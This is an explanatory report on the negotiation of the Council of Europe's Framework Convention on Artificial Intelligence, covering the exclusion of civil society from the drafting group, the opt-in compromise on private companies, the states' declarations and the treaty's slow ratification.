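# Private companies, national security and closed drafting: the disputes over the Council of Europe AI treaty

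## The treaty, the committee that wrote it and where it stands

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is the first legally binding international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI). A committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states based in Strasbourg, negotiated it from 2022 to 2024. States that ratify it must keep the design and use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they have a good deal of freedom in how they do this. By late October 2026, twenty states and the European Union had signed the Convention. Only the Union had ratified it, and it was not yet in force.

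### The Council of Europe and how it makes a treaty

The Council of Europe, often confused with the European Union, is a separate organisation founded in 1949 and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. The Council of the European Union, where EU governments vote on laws, is another separate body. All 27 EU countries belong to the Council of Europe, along with 19 others, including the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Switzerland and Ukraine. It cannot legislate, and its treaties bind only the countries that ratify them, whereas an EU regulation applies directly in every EU country. Countries outside Europe can also join Council of Europe treaties. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, an interview-based study of the AI treaty negotiations, Wade Hoxtell (2025) of the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank, points to the organisation's earlier treaties on cybercrime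 and data protection, which gained ground well beyond Europe.

A Council of Europe treaty begins with an instruction from the Committee of Ministers, the decision-making body in which every member government has a seat. A specialist committee then negotiates a draft. The ministers send the draft to the Parliamentary Assembly, a body of national parliamentarians, for an opinion, then adopt the final text. Governments sign the treaty to show that they intend to join, and ratify it to commit themselves. It takes effect once enough governments have ratified it.

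Ævarsdóttir (2024), the Icelandic parliamentarian who prepared the Assembly's opinion, records in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the Committee of Ministers received the draft on 15 March 2024 and passed it to the Assembly on 20 March. The Assembly's legal affairs committee unanimously backed a draft opinion on 16 April. The ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May, nine weeks after receiving it. The draft opinion proposed eleven changes, including protection for whistleblowers, a new article on health and the environment, and a role for national parliaments in following up the treaty. The adopted articles contain none of them. The Assembly can only advise, and it did so after the governments had agreed on the text.

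### What the Convention requires

The Convention places its duties on states, which must then regulate others. Article 1 (Council of Europe, 2024, treaty series no. 225) requires each Party (a state, or the EU, that has ratified) to "adopt or maintain" laws, administrative rules or other measures that give effect to the treaty. These should be stricter where harm is more likely or more severe. The substantive provisions are in Chapters II to VI.

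Chapter II contains two general obligations. Parties must keep AI activities consistent with the human rights law that already applies to them, and they must try to protect democratic institutions, the courts and people's ability to form opinions freely. Chapter III adds seven principles:

- human dignity and individual autonomy
- transparency and oversight
- accountability and responsibility
- equality and non-discrimination
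- privacy and data protection
- reliability
- safe innovation, which here means supervised environments for testing new systems

Chapters IV and V cover remedies and risk. If a welfare office uses an AI system to decide who receives a benefit, Chapter IV requires the Party to have rules under which the office documents the system, claimants can learn enough to contest a decision, and a competent authority accepts complaints. Chapter V requires measures to identify and reduce the system's possible harm to rights, with monitoring throughout its life and, where appropriate, testing before first use. Parties must also assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban, although the Convention itself bans none.

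Chapter VI covers implementation. It forbids discrimination in applying the treaty, calls on Parties to take account of children and people with disabilities, and encourages public consultation and digital education. It also protects any stronger rights that people already have under other laws.

The treaty's duties vary in strength with their wording. Parties "shall ensure" that people have procedural safeguards when an AI system significantly affects their rights, but need only "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with a machine. Most duties also carry qualifiers such as "as appropriate" or a reference to domestic law. The Explanatory Report, the treaty's official commentary (Council of Europe, 2024), states that the Convention creates no new human rights. Parties may rely on laws they already have, and their measures may include guidance without legal force. A country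 with extensive data protection and equality law could therefore ratify the treaty and change rather little, while a country without such law would have to change much more.

Supervision is light. Each Party must name at least one independent domestic body to oversee compliance, and must report to the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all those that have ratified the treaty, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can make recommendations on how to interpret the treaty. The treaty has no dedicated court, and Parties settle disagreements about the text by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice.

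### Who sat in the committee

The Committee of Ministers set up the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) in September 2019 to do the preparatory work. In its feasibility study of December 2020, CAHAI argued for a new binding treaty rather than a non-binding text or an update of older treaties. Respondents to a public consultation in spring 2021 broadly supported that choice, but they already disagreed about direct regulation of companies and how strong the monitoring should be. CAHAI finished in December 2021 with a paper on the possible elements of a legal framework, and the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in January 2022 to negotiate the treaty.

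Each of the 46 member states had one vote in the plenary, the CAI's full meeting, according to the committee's terms of reference as reproduced in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. The other participants had no vote. They included the EU, for which its executive, the European Commission, negotiated, and international bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO. They also included observer states, countries outside the Council of Europe that joined the talks: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page also lists Cameroon, Ecuador and Ghana, which the Explanatory Report does not name among the negotiators.

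Finally, 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as non-governmental observers, according to the Explanatory Report. Human Rights Watch, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch attended, as did the International Chamber of Commerce, Microsoft and Meta. They could comment in writing and speak in the plenary, but they were not part of the smaller Drafting Group, where potential Parties wrote the text.

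Hoxtell found that the Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations, although neither had a vote. EU countries held 27 of the 46 votes, but many of them, including Germany and France, cared more about attracting a wide range of signatories than about an ambitious text. That gave a large country outside the Council of Europe, such as the United States, considerable leverage, because it could decline to sign.

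### Why the EU started late

The Commission needed authorisation from the EU's member governments to negotiate for the Union, and it did not have it when the CAI first met in April 2022. On 30 June the Committee of Ministers told the CAI to proceed quickly with a binding treaty, as EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)414* (2022) records. The Commission asked for a mandate on 18 August. In October the governments were still discussing a compromise text with two options, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). They granted the mandate on 21 November, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022).

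The delay stemmed from the AI Act, the EU's own regulation on AI, which the Commission had proposed in 2021 and which was still making its way through the EU institutions. The EU can conclude an international agreement that is likely to affect common EU rules, but the most important of those rules, the AI Act, was not yet final. Commission officials did not want to accept treaty language in Strasbourg that might contradict what legislators in Brussels later agreed. Hoxtell's interviewees said that these officials deliberately slowed the CAI until they had their mandate, so that serious negotiation began only in spring 2023. The meeting schedule is consistent with this account, since the CAI held two plenaries in 2022 and then four between January and early June 2023. But the schedule cannot establish motive, and the claim about intent rests on two interviews.

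Once it could negotiate, the Commission sought a treaty that matched the AI Act's approach, with obligations scaled to risk, and hoped to spread that approach abroad. But it had little need for a strict treaty within the EU, because companies and authorities there would have to comply with the Act anyway. EU negotiators could therefore accept looser wording in return for more signatures without weakening EU rules. The governments' mandate also left out national security, which limited what the Commission could offer on that subject.

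### From first draft to signature

The committee published three drafts on the way to the final text.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 to 2021 | CAHAI studies the need for a treaty and its possible contents |
| 4 to 6 April 2022 | First CAI plenary |
| February 2023 | CAI releases the "revised zero draft", the starting text |
| July 2023 | Consolidated working draft, after the first reading |
| 18 December 2023 | Draft with the results of the second reading |
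| 11 to 14 March 2024 | Tenth plenary finalises the text |
| 17 May 2024 | Committee of Ministers adopts the Convention |
| 5 September 2024 | Convention opens for signature in Vilnius |

Sources differ on when the first draft became public. Ævarsdóttir gives 6 January 2023, while Digital Watch and Hoxtell both say February. Most likely, the document was dated January and released in February.

After the adoption, the CAI turned to HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The CAI's mandate ended in 2025, and the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) has replaced it.

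### Signatures, one ratification and no entry into force

The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories in October 2026. Ten signed on the first day: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Montenegro followed in November 2024, although the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) lists it among the first-day signatories. Canada, Japan, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine, Uruguay and Bosnia and Herzegovina signed in 2025, and Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania signed in the first half of 2026. Six of the eleven observer states that negotiated the text, including Australia and Mexico, have not signed.

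Only the EU has ratified the treaty. The European Parliament gave its required consent on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its summary *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Union then ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

Article 30 requires five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three. The European Commission proposed that the Union become a Party alone, without its 27 countries, arguing that the treaty overlaps so heavily with the AI Act that only the Union has the power to conclude it. No EU country appears separately in the Dutch database. In practice, the three must therefore come from the 19 members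 outside the EU, of which 15 have signed and none has ratified.

The Commission wants the Union to have 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties. If the Union does not get them, the Commission would propose letting the EU countries join as well. But the Conference settles its voting rules only after the Convention enters into force, so they would probably join too late to help reach the threshold.

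The Convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which begins once it has enough ratifications. If the four missing ratifications all arrived in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027. Countries that took no part in the negotiations can join only by invitation, and only once the treaty is in force.

The negotiation involved three disputes. Governments and non-governmental observers disagreed over who could attend the drafting sessions. Delegations disagreed over whether the treaty should bind private companies as well as public authorities, and whether it should cover AI used for national security and defence.

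## The closing of the drafting group to non-governmental observers

The first dispute was about access to the drafting. In September 2022 the CAI set up a Drafting Group that only potential Parties could join, and in January 2023 it refused to let non-governmental observers in, even to watch. Participants also disagreed about whether the committee had made the September decision.

### The proposal of September 2022

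The second plenary met in Strasbourg from 21 to 23 September 2022 to discuss the "zero draft", a first text presented by the committee's chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider. The Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023) records that some delegations wanted a small drafting group and others wanted several groups working in parallel. According to the report, the outcome was a single Drafting Group, made up of potential Parties and reporting to the plenary. The report does not name the country that proposed the idea.

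The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business association with observer status, attributes the proposal to the United States in *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, a report misdated January 2022. The ICC adds that Canada and the United Kingdom spoke in support.

Any state that might ratify the treaty counted as a potential Party, so the United States and Canada could join the group even though they had no vote. Bodies that cannot ratify treaties had to stay out, including the non-governmental observers and parts of the Council of Europe itself, such as its Commissioner for Human Rights.

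### The observers' letter and the chair's reply

On 4 January 2023, a week before the next plenary, six organisations sent the committee a letter of protest. They were AlgorithmWatch, the Centre for AI and Digital Policy, Fair Trials, Homo Digitalis, the Istanbul Bar Association and the Conference of INGOs, which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe. They asked for seats in the Drafting Group or, failing that, permission to observe it. According to Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process to draft EU AI*, a trade-press summary of the dispute, they also accused the Council of Europe in the letter of ignoring its own "standards on civil participation in political decision-making".

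The CAI's Bureau, the nine-member group that prepares its meetings, discussed the letter the next day. It advised the committee to keep the decision and to explain more clearly how observers would stay involved (Council of Europe, *3rd Bureau Meeting, Abridged Report*, 2023).

The organisations repeated their request at the plenary of 11 to 13 January, this time asking only to sit in silently. The Conference of INGOs pointed out that the CAI's terms of reference list it as a participant, alongside the Parliamentary Assembly and the European Court of Human Rights, rather than as an observer. Four member-state delegations supported closer observation of the drafting, according to the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023). Schneider replied that the committee had already decided the matter, and asked the voting members whether they wanted to revise that decision. He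 said that Council of Europe treaty-making normally involved outside groups, but that not every discussion had to be open to everyone. The committee upheld its decision.

According to the ICC's account of the same debate, Slovenia and Austria, probably two of the four delegations, echoed the observers' call, and for a while a reversal seemed possible. Then the United Kingdom and the EU suggested upholding the decision, and all the other countries agreed.

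### Had the committee decided anything in September?

According to the official account, the January debate was about whether to reopen a settled question. The ICC disputes this, saying that the committee never formally approved the American proposal by consensus and that the minutes presented it as if it had. The news outlet Euractiv reported the same in January 2023. Its anonymous sources added that the United States had put pressure on the Secretariat, the Council of Europe staff who serve the committee, and that the organisation wanted the United States to sign the treaty. The civil liberties group Statewatch quotes the article in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

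The Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting, List of Decisions* (2022) weakens the claim about the minutes. It is dated 23 September 2022, the last day of the meeting, and already includes the Drafting Group. Adopting the list was the final item on the agenda. If the date is right, the Secretariat did not slip the decision into the minutes months later. The Bureau also treated the group as agreed when it met in November.

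However, the list does not show how the committee consented. A body that works by consensus can adopt a list of decisions without approving each item separately, and people in the room can easily miss one. *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022), the ICC's own summary of the September meeting, does not mention the Drafting Group, although the ICC was about to lose access to the drafting. The summary is short, so the omission proves little, but it suggests that the decision did not stand out at the time. Most likely, the proposal passed as part of the list, without a clear moment of approval. The claim that the United States put pressure on the Secretariat comes only from unnamed sources.

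Schneider's ruling meant that in January opponents of a closed drafting group had to persuade the committee to reverse an earlier decision. Without that decision, supporters would have had to win the committee's agreement to close the group. But the procedural complaint was much weaker after the January meeting, because the members had heard the objections and chosen to keep the group closed.

Accounts of the EU's role also differ. Hoxtell interviewed a Commission representative and a civil society representative in 2025, and found that the Commission at first favoured open drafting but gave way after some EU governments sided with the United Kingdom and the United States. This is compatible with the ICC's account if the Commission changed its position before the January plenary. The ICC wrote its report close to the event, so it is the better guide to what the EU said at the plenary. Hoxtell's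 interviews are the only evidence of the Commission's earlier preference.

### How the drafting worked

In January the committee endorsed a cycle that Schneider had proposed to keep observers involved:

1. The plenary discussed part of the treaty, and everyone present, including observers, could comment and propose wording.
2. The Drafting Group met immediately afterwards, behind closed doors, and revised the text.
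3. Within a few days, all plenary participants were to receive the revised text and the reasons for the changes.
4. They could send comments and new proposals until the next plenary.
5. The next plenary discussed the revised text, and the Drafting Group took it up again.

The chapter on the Conference of the Parties went through this cycle in early 2023. The plenary commented on it in February, and the Drafting Group then rewrote it. In April the plenary discussed adding details on how outside groups could take part in the Conference, according to the Council of Europe's *5th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023). The proposals then went back to the Drafting Group, where observers could not follow them.

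Confidentiality made it harder for observers to use the opportunities they had. In February 2023 Schneider complained that someone had leaked documents and the positions of individual delegations. The Secretariat responded by raising the classification of papers from "restricted" to "confidential", according to the Council of Europe's *4th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023). One of Hoxtell's interviewees, a private sector representative, said that classified drafts limited what observers could ask of their own members. This particularly affected umbrella bodies, which represent others. At the same meeting the committee agreed to publish the revised zero draft, which predated the closed negotiations. The public did not see a draft reflecting those negotiations until July.

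Hoxtell found that observers also had little time to study new drafts, and that civil society groups often repeated their written comments aloud in the plenary to make sure delegations had noticed them. The Council of Europe's *8th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023) shows that in December 2023 the Drafting Group re-examined all eight chapters in the two days before the plenary opened. The group had the observers' written comments, but the observers must have had very little time to study the result.

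The promised alternation of plenary and drafting meetings was also strained, with no plenary between 2 June and 24 October 2023. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (2023) reported in June that governments planned four or five informal drafting meetings and only one more plenary before adoption. The CAI eventually held four more plenaries, which gave observers more chances to respond than that plan would have allowed.

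### The arguments for and against closure

Supporters of the closed group wanted frank negotiation. Schneider argued that delegates must be able to take a position without seeing it quoted in public, and officials told Hoxtell that leaks had already complicated the talks. According to Euractiv, governments did not want the public to know their positions, especially as the United States was trying to narrow the treaty's scope.

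The leaks mentioned in the committee's records date from early 2023, after the September decision. Around that time, Statewatch published the zero draft and the written comments of several governments. Leaks are therefore a better explanation for why the CAI tightened its rules than for why it created the group. Closing the group did not stop the leaks. In June 2023 Euractiv quoted the wording of an American proposal. The United States had also presented that proposal in a plenary, however, so the source may have been outside the Drafting Group.

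Officials also cited speed as a reason for closing the group. The terms of reference set a deadline of 15 November 2023, and the committee missed it by four months. The EU's late negotiating mandate caused at least part of the delay, so the missed deadline does not show whether observers in the drafting group would have slowed the work further.

Schneider's other two arguments were that the working method was consistent with long-established intergovernmental practice, and that civil society, academia and industry had already contributed extensively to CAHAI, whose conclusions fed into the zero draft.

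The sharpest reply was *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy*, published on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog on 24 January 2023. It was written by Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes of the Centre for AI and Digital Policy, one of the six organisations behind the letter. They saw CAHAI as a reason to keep the drafting open, because civil society had attended all its meetings for two years and was now losing access just as governments began to write binding text.

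The comparison is partly persuasive. The Council of Europe's *CAHAI Composition* (2022) lists 26 internet companies and 17 human rights, civil society and academic organisations among CAHAI's participants, and Hoxtell notes that non-state members could also join its working groups. But CAHAI's preparatory work did not commit any government to anything, and governments normally guard treaty negotiations more closely. On the other hand, a consultation that ended in 2021 could not cover the compromises that governments made in 2023 and 2024, which determined the treaty's scope.

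The article also blames a bad precedent. It argues that the Council of Europe copied the drafting process of its Cybercrime Convention, which it places shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when police cooperation was the priority. But negotiations on that treaty began in 1997 and ministers adopted it in November 2001, so governments had written nearly all of it before the attacks. The article makes a more useful comparison with the modernisation of the Council of Europe's data protection convention, in which it says civil society took part. This suggests that custom did not require closed drafting.

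Their most serious charge, which Hoxtell shares, is that closure contradicted the CAI's terms of reference. Under these terms, the committee must base its work on "an inclusive consultation process" and, "where relevant", help strengthen the "meaningful participation of civil society in its work". Observers have the right to send representatives to the committee, but the terms do not mention drafting groups. The wording is so loose that a closed group combined with regular consultation is hard to call a breach. The better complaint is that secrecy and short deadlines made the consultation less meaningful than it was meant to be.

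### What the observers still changed

After January, civil society groups focused on the treaty's content. On 28 January seven of them, including the newly admitted consumer organisation BEUC, signed Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023). They noted that they were not part of the drafting group but no longer asked to join it. Most of the letter lists demands for the text, including that it cover companies and national security. The signatories also cited an EU court ruling from the same week on the transparency of committee meetings, but acknowledged that it did not bind the Council of Europe.

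In a second letter on 4 July, civil society groups said they "deeply regret" the exclusion of both observers and the Council of Europe's own participants, according to *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). ECNL represented the Conference of INGOs in the CAI.

Hoxtell credits civil society with several gains, including the duty in Article 16 to carry out impact assessments. A government negotiator told him that the observers' arguments had influenced delegations' positions and the final wording. But the zero draft of September 2022 already had a chapter on risk and impact assessment, so the observers may have helped to keep this duty rather than introduce it. Both letters asked for mandatory assessments that the public could read, but Article 16 does not require governments to publish them.

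With the EU's open support, the observers also won language on environmental impact assessments in the Explanatory Report. The success was modest because the zero draft had covered sustainability and environmental protection in its chapter on principles, while the final treaty has no article on either. Another gain was a change to the wording on national security.

Companies had less to lose from the closed group. Hoxtell found that their representatives offered little input once they realised the treaty would impose no new obligations directly on companies, and that their attendance fell considerably after July 2023.

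When the treaty opened for signature in September 2024, the Council of Europe's Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, credited "the open and inclusive approach by which it was drafted". That describes the plenaries and the rounds of comments reasonably well, but not the sessions where governments settled the wording.

### Who may attend the Conference of the Parties

Non-governmental access will be at issue again once the treaty is in force. Under Article 23, only representatives of the Parties are members of the Conference of the Parties. One of their tasks is to facilitate cooperation with "relevant stakeholders", including through public hearings "where appropriate". Hoxtell reads this as a mandate for outside participation and hopes that civil society can use the Conference to scrutinise governments. However, the article gives no organisation a seat, a right to speak or access to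 documents, and it lets the Parties decide when a hearing is appropriate.

The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force. Those rules could let non-governmental observers attend every session or only occasional hearings, and a single Party could block either arrangement.

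## Whether the treaty binds private companies

Governments argued more about the treaty's scope than about any other provision, according to Ævarsdóttir, who attended several plenaries for the Parliamentary Assembly. Much of the argument was about whether the treaty should cover companies in the same way as public authorities. Some delegations wanted this, while others would accept duties only for the public sector. The final compromise requires every Party to address the risks from companies' AI systems but lets each Party decide how.

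### The opt-in and opt-out models

Hoxtell describes two competing models. Under the opt-in model, companies would fall outside the treaty unless a state publicly chose to include them. Under the opt-out model, the treaty would cover companies unless a state exempted them. A state could keep its own companies out under either model, but under the opt-out model it would have to make that choice publicly.

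The United States insisted on the opt-in model. Its negotiators said from the beginning that they could accept binding rules for government use of AI, but not for the private sector. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, so the Biden administration could act only within existing law, and its executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. The negotiators made one exception, for companies working on behalf of public agencies, because Congress had already given the administration authority in that area.

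Hoxtell names Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom as supporters of the American position. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, by Babická and Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, cites media reports that Israel also supported it. Other evidence on individual countries is thin because the Council of Europe keeps negotiating positions confidential, but some early written comments leaked. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft* (2022), Japan called the scope "unclear and too broad", although its specific objections concerned defence. Statewatch noted that the British comments, unlike those of several other delegations, did not ask for the treaty to cover companies.

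The European Commission supported the opt-out model. Its officials argued that a treaty that did not cover companies could do little about AI's effects on society, and they wanted the text to show that companies have responsibilities too. The opt-out model was also closer to the AI Act, which regulates both companies and public bodies. But the Commission could not easily insist, because many EU governments cared more about the number of signatories.

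### How the clause changed

The drafts treated companies that were not working for the state in very different ways.

| Text | Companies not acting for the state |
|---|---|
| Zero drafts, June 2022 and January 2023 | Expressly covered |
| Working draft, July 2023 | Covered by general wording that mentions neither public nor private bodies |
| December 2023, option A | As in July 2023 |
| December 2023, option B | Not directly covered, but Parties take "appropriate steps" |
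| December 2023, option C | Covered, but Parties address the risks "progressively" |
| New options before the final plenary, March 2024 | Covered unless a state opts out |
| Final text, March 2024 | Parties must address the risks and declare how |

In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vladislava Stoyanova of Lund University quotes the zero drafts as covering AI activities whether "undertaken by public or private actors". Statewatch was therefore wrong to say that the zero draft applied only to the public sector. The error may stem from Article 6 of that draft, which set stricter rules for public bodies.

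The phrase about private actors is missing from the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 7 July. Stoyanova concludes that this draft gave up direct regulation of companies. But Ævarsdóttir supported the nearly identical wording of option A because it did not exclude companies. Her reading is more convincing, because the clause applied to all AI activities that could interfere with human rights and had no exception for companies. Options B and C would also have served little purpose if option A had already left companies out. The July wording was only a proposal by the chair and the Secretariat, and the committee had not yet discussed it.

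The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December contained all three options, so the second reading had not chosen between them. Under option C, states would have had to take "all appropriate measures, including legislation" for public authorities, but only gradual steps for companies.

Shortly before the last plenary in March 2024, delegations received new options based on the opt-out model. One set strict conditions for opting out and still required states that opted out to take steps against the risks from companies. Ævarsdóttir would have accepted this version, because it covered companies by default and she expected only a minority of states to opt out. But the Drafting Group produced a different compromise at the very end of the talks, and she complained that the plenary had no time to debate it meaningfully. Observers could not attend the Drafting Group, so they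 had little chance to influence the clause they cared about most.

The final wording resembles a mixture of options B and C. As in option B, the treaty applies directly to public authorities and to private actors working for them. Like option C, it also requires governments to address "risks and impacts" from other private actors, but it omits the word "progressively", which would have let governments postpone action.

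### What Article 3(1) requires

Article 3(1)(a) of the Council of Europe treaty requires each Party to apply it to public authorities and to "private actors acting on their behalf". The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report gives two examples of such actors, companies under contract to a public authority and private providers of public services. If a ministry pays a recruitment firm to screen applicants with AI, the treaty covers the screening. Stoyanova points out that this follows the general law of state responsibility, under which a state answers for bodies that exercise its authority or act under its direction. She adds that lawyers could dispute what "acting on behalf" of the state means. A subsidised private school, for example, might be hard to classify.

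Article 3(1)(b) deals with all other private actors, such as a supermarket chain that uses the same software to hire its own staff. Each Party "shall address" the risks and impacts of their AI activities in line with the treaty's purpose. In a declaration made at signature or ratification, the Party must state which of two methods it will use:

- applying Chapters II to VI, which contain the treaty's substantive provisions, to private actors
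- taking "other appropriate measures"

A Party may amend its declaration at any time. According to the Explanatory Report, the drafters expected states that chose other measures to do more as their regulation of the private sector developed. But the treaty does not prevent a government from moving from full application to other measures.

Whichever method it chooses, a Party may not derogate from its existing international human rights obligations. For Council of Europe members, these include a duty under the European Convention on Human Rights to protect people from abuses by private actors. The rule prevents governments from using the AI treaty to weaken such duties, but it does not create similar duties for countries that lack them.

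Article 24 requires each Party to report to the Conference of the Parties on what it has done about both public authorities and private actors. Negotiators added this requirement as part of the compromise on scope, and Ævarsdóttir sees it as making up for the unequal treatment of the two sectors. The Conference can also examine the effects of declarations, but its recommendations are not binding.

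The treaty is only partly opt-in. Chapters II to VI extend to ordinary companies only if a state decides that they should, which supports Hoxtell's conclusion that the opt-in model prevailed. But even a state that does not extend them has a binding duty to address the risks from those companies, and the Explanatory Report makes clear that acknowledging the risks is not enough. A state cannot avoid this duty with a reservation, because the only one the treaty allows concerns federal states. Each Party must also declare how it will meet the duty, a requirement the Commission secured.

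However, a state can do very little and still meet the duty. It need not pass new legislation, and the Explanatory Report allows "administrative and voluntary measures". A government could encourage employers to sign a code of conduct on hiring software and argue that this was an appropriate measure. Babická and Giacomin criticise both the treaty and the Explanatory Report for leaving unclear what "other appropriate measures" can be.

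Stoyanova finds it hard to distinguish applying Chapters II to VI from taking other measures. Even a Party that applies those chapters may do so through existing laws or non-binding guidance. The distinction should matter more when the Conference of the Parties reviews national reports. It can check a Party that applies the chapters against specific requirements, such as a way for people to complain, but it can check a Party that takes other measures only against the treaty's general purpose.

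### Three declarations and one hiring tool

The Dutch government's Treaty Database listed three Article 3 declarations in October 2026, from Norway, Ukraine and the EU. The other 18 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, can wait until they ratify to make theirs. Norway and Ukraine have not ratified either, so their declarations have no practical effect yet.

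A private retailer might rank job applicants with an AI system that unfairly marks down older people. The treaty's Explanatory Report lists recruitment among the uses of AI that could harm human rights.

**Norway** declared on 5 September 2024 that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. Once bound by the treaty, Norway would need measures to ensure that the retailer's system respects the ban on discrimination, and rules on assessing the system's risks and, where appropriate, testing it before use. Rejected applicants would have to be able to complain to a competent authority and, where appropriate, get enough information to contest the decision. They would rely on Norwegian law rather than on the treaty.

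The EU declared on 15 May 2026 that it would also apply Chapters II to VI, through the AI Act and possibly other EU law. The decision approving the treaty, reproduced by EU Monitor, provides for implementation "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The treaty therefore adds no separate duties for the retailer. The AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, so their developers must manage risks and document how the systems work, and employers must assign people to oversee them.

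The EU has postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If the treaty enters into force before December 2027, it will bind the EU before the AI Act's main rules on hiring tools apply. In the meantime, rejected applicants will depend on other EU law, such as the rules on data protection and discrimination. The EU filed its declaration ten weeks before the postponement took effect and has not amended the declaration since. Because the declaration refers to the Act as a whole, the protection the EU promised in it can change whenever the Act is amended.

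Ukraine declared on 15 May 2025 that it would take "other appropriate measures", without naming any. It could pass a strict law on hiring tools, or publish guidance for employers and promote a voluntary code. The treaty would not oblige it to give rejected applicants information about the ranking or a way to complain, as long as it addressed the risk of discrimination by other means. Ukraine would still have to report on those measures, and the European Convention on Human Rights would still apply. If a Ukrainian ministry used the same system to hire civil servants, Chapters II to VI would apply in full.

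### The objections

Civil society groups argued that a treaty that left out companies would miss the main source of harm. In a January 2024 appeal quoted by Hoxtell, AlgorithmWatch warned that leaving them out "would send a dangerous signal". Hoxtell also cites Karine Caunes of the Centre for AI and Digital Policy, who argued that most risks to human rights and democracy come from how companies design and use AI. In March 2024, a joint open letter to the negotiators described the exclusion of companies as a "blank check".

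The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, took part in the negotiations as a member of the EU delegation. In a statement on 11 March 2024, the opening day of the final plenary, the EDPS (2024) pointed out that the Committee of Ministers had asked for an instrument "of a transversal character" (one that applies across sectors). It argued that limiting the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them would contradict that instruction. The EDPS also warned that the draft's general and "largely declarative" provisions would lead countries to apply the treaty differently, and regretted that the draft prohibited no uses of AI outright.

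The final clause partly addresses the first point, because Parties have a duty concerning companies. But the warning about uneven application has proved correct. Among only three declarations, one commits to full application, one relies on a law whose main duties the EU has since postponed, and one does not specify the measures.

Human rights bodies objected that governments must already protect people from abuses by companies. On 13 March the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights called for states to be required to create a legal framework against violations by both the public and private sectors. The next day the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, an observer in the talks, called accepting non-binding regulation for companies "an important protection gap".

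The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) adopted its opinion on 18 April 2024 by 66 votes to none, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. It called the separate approach to companies "a significant loophole". It also considered the system of declarations bad for legal certainty and contrary to the principle that states must protect people from abuses by private actors. The last criticism goes too far, because the clause expressly preserves states' existing obligations. The loophole is more serious outside Europe, where the European Convention on Human Rights does not apply.

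The Assembly did not propose amending the clause, because Ævarsdóttir thought it unrealistic to reopen the compromise. Instead, it called on all Council of Europe members to apply Chapters II to VI to companies when they ratified, and on the Conference of the Parties to review how every Party dealt with the private sector. Of the 15 member states that have signed, only Norway has so far promised full application. Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the remaining 13 have made no declaration.

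### Was a weaker clause worth the signatures?

Defenders of the compromise mainly argue that a stricter text would have driven away important countries. Hoxtell's interviewees saw the opt-in model as a way to attract governments that were unwilling or politically unable to regulate their companies, and American negotiators insisted that they could not sign without it. The committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, argued that rules on AI had to be "binding yet flexible", so that countries could fit them into their own legal systems.

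This prediction was correct about signatures. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Canada and Japan have all signed, but none of them has ratified. The United States has not filed an Article 3 declaration either, and the Trump administration has rescinded the executive order on AI that had shaped the American position. The United States, which gained most from the compromise, therefore has no obligation under the treaty to address the risks from its companies. Two years is not an unusually long wait for ratification, so the compromise may still lead these countries to join.

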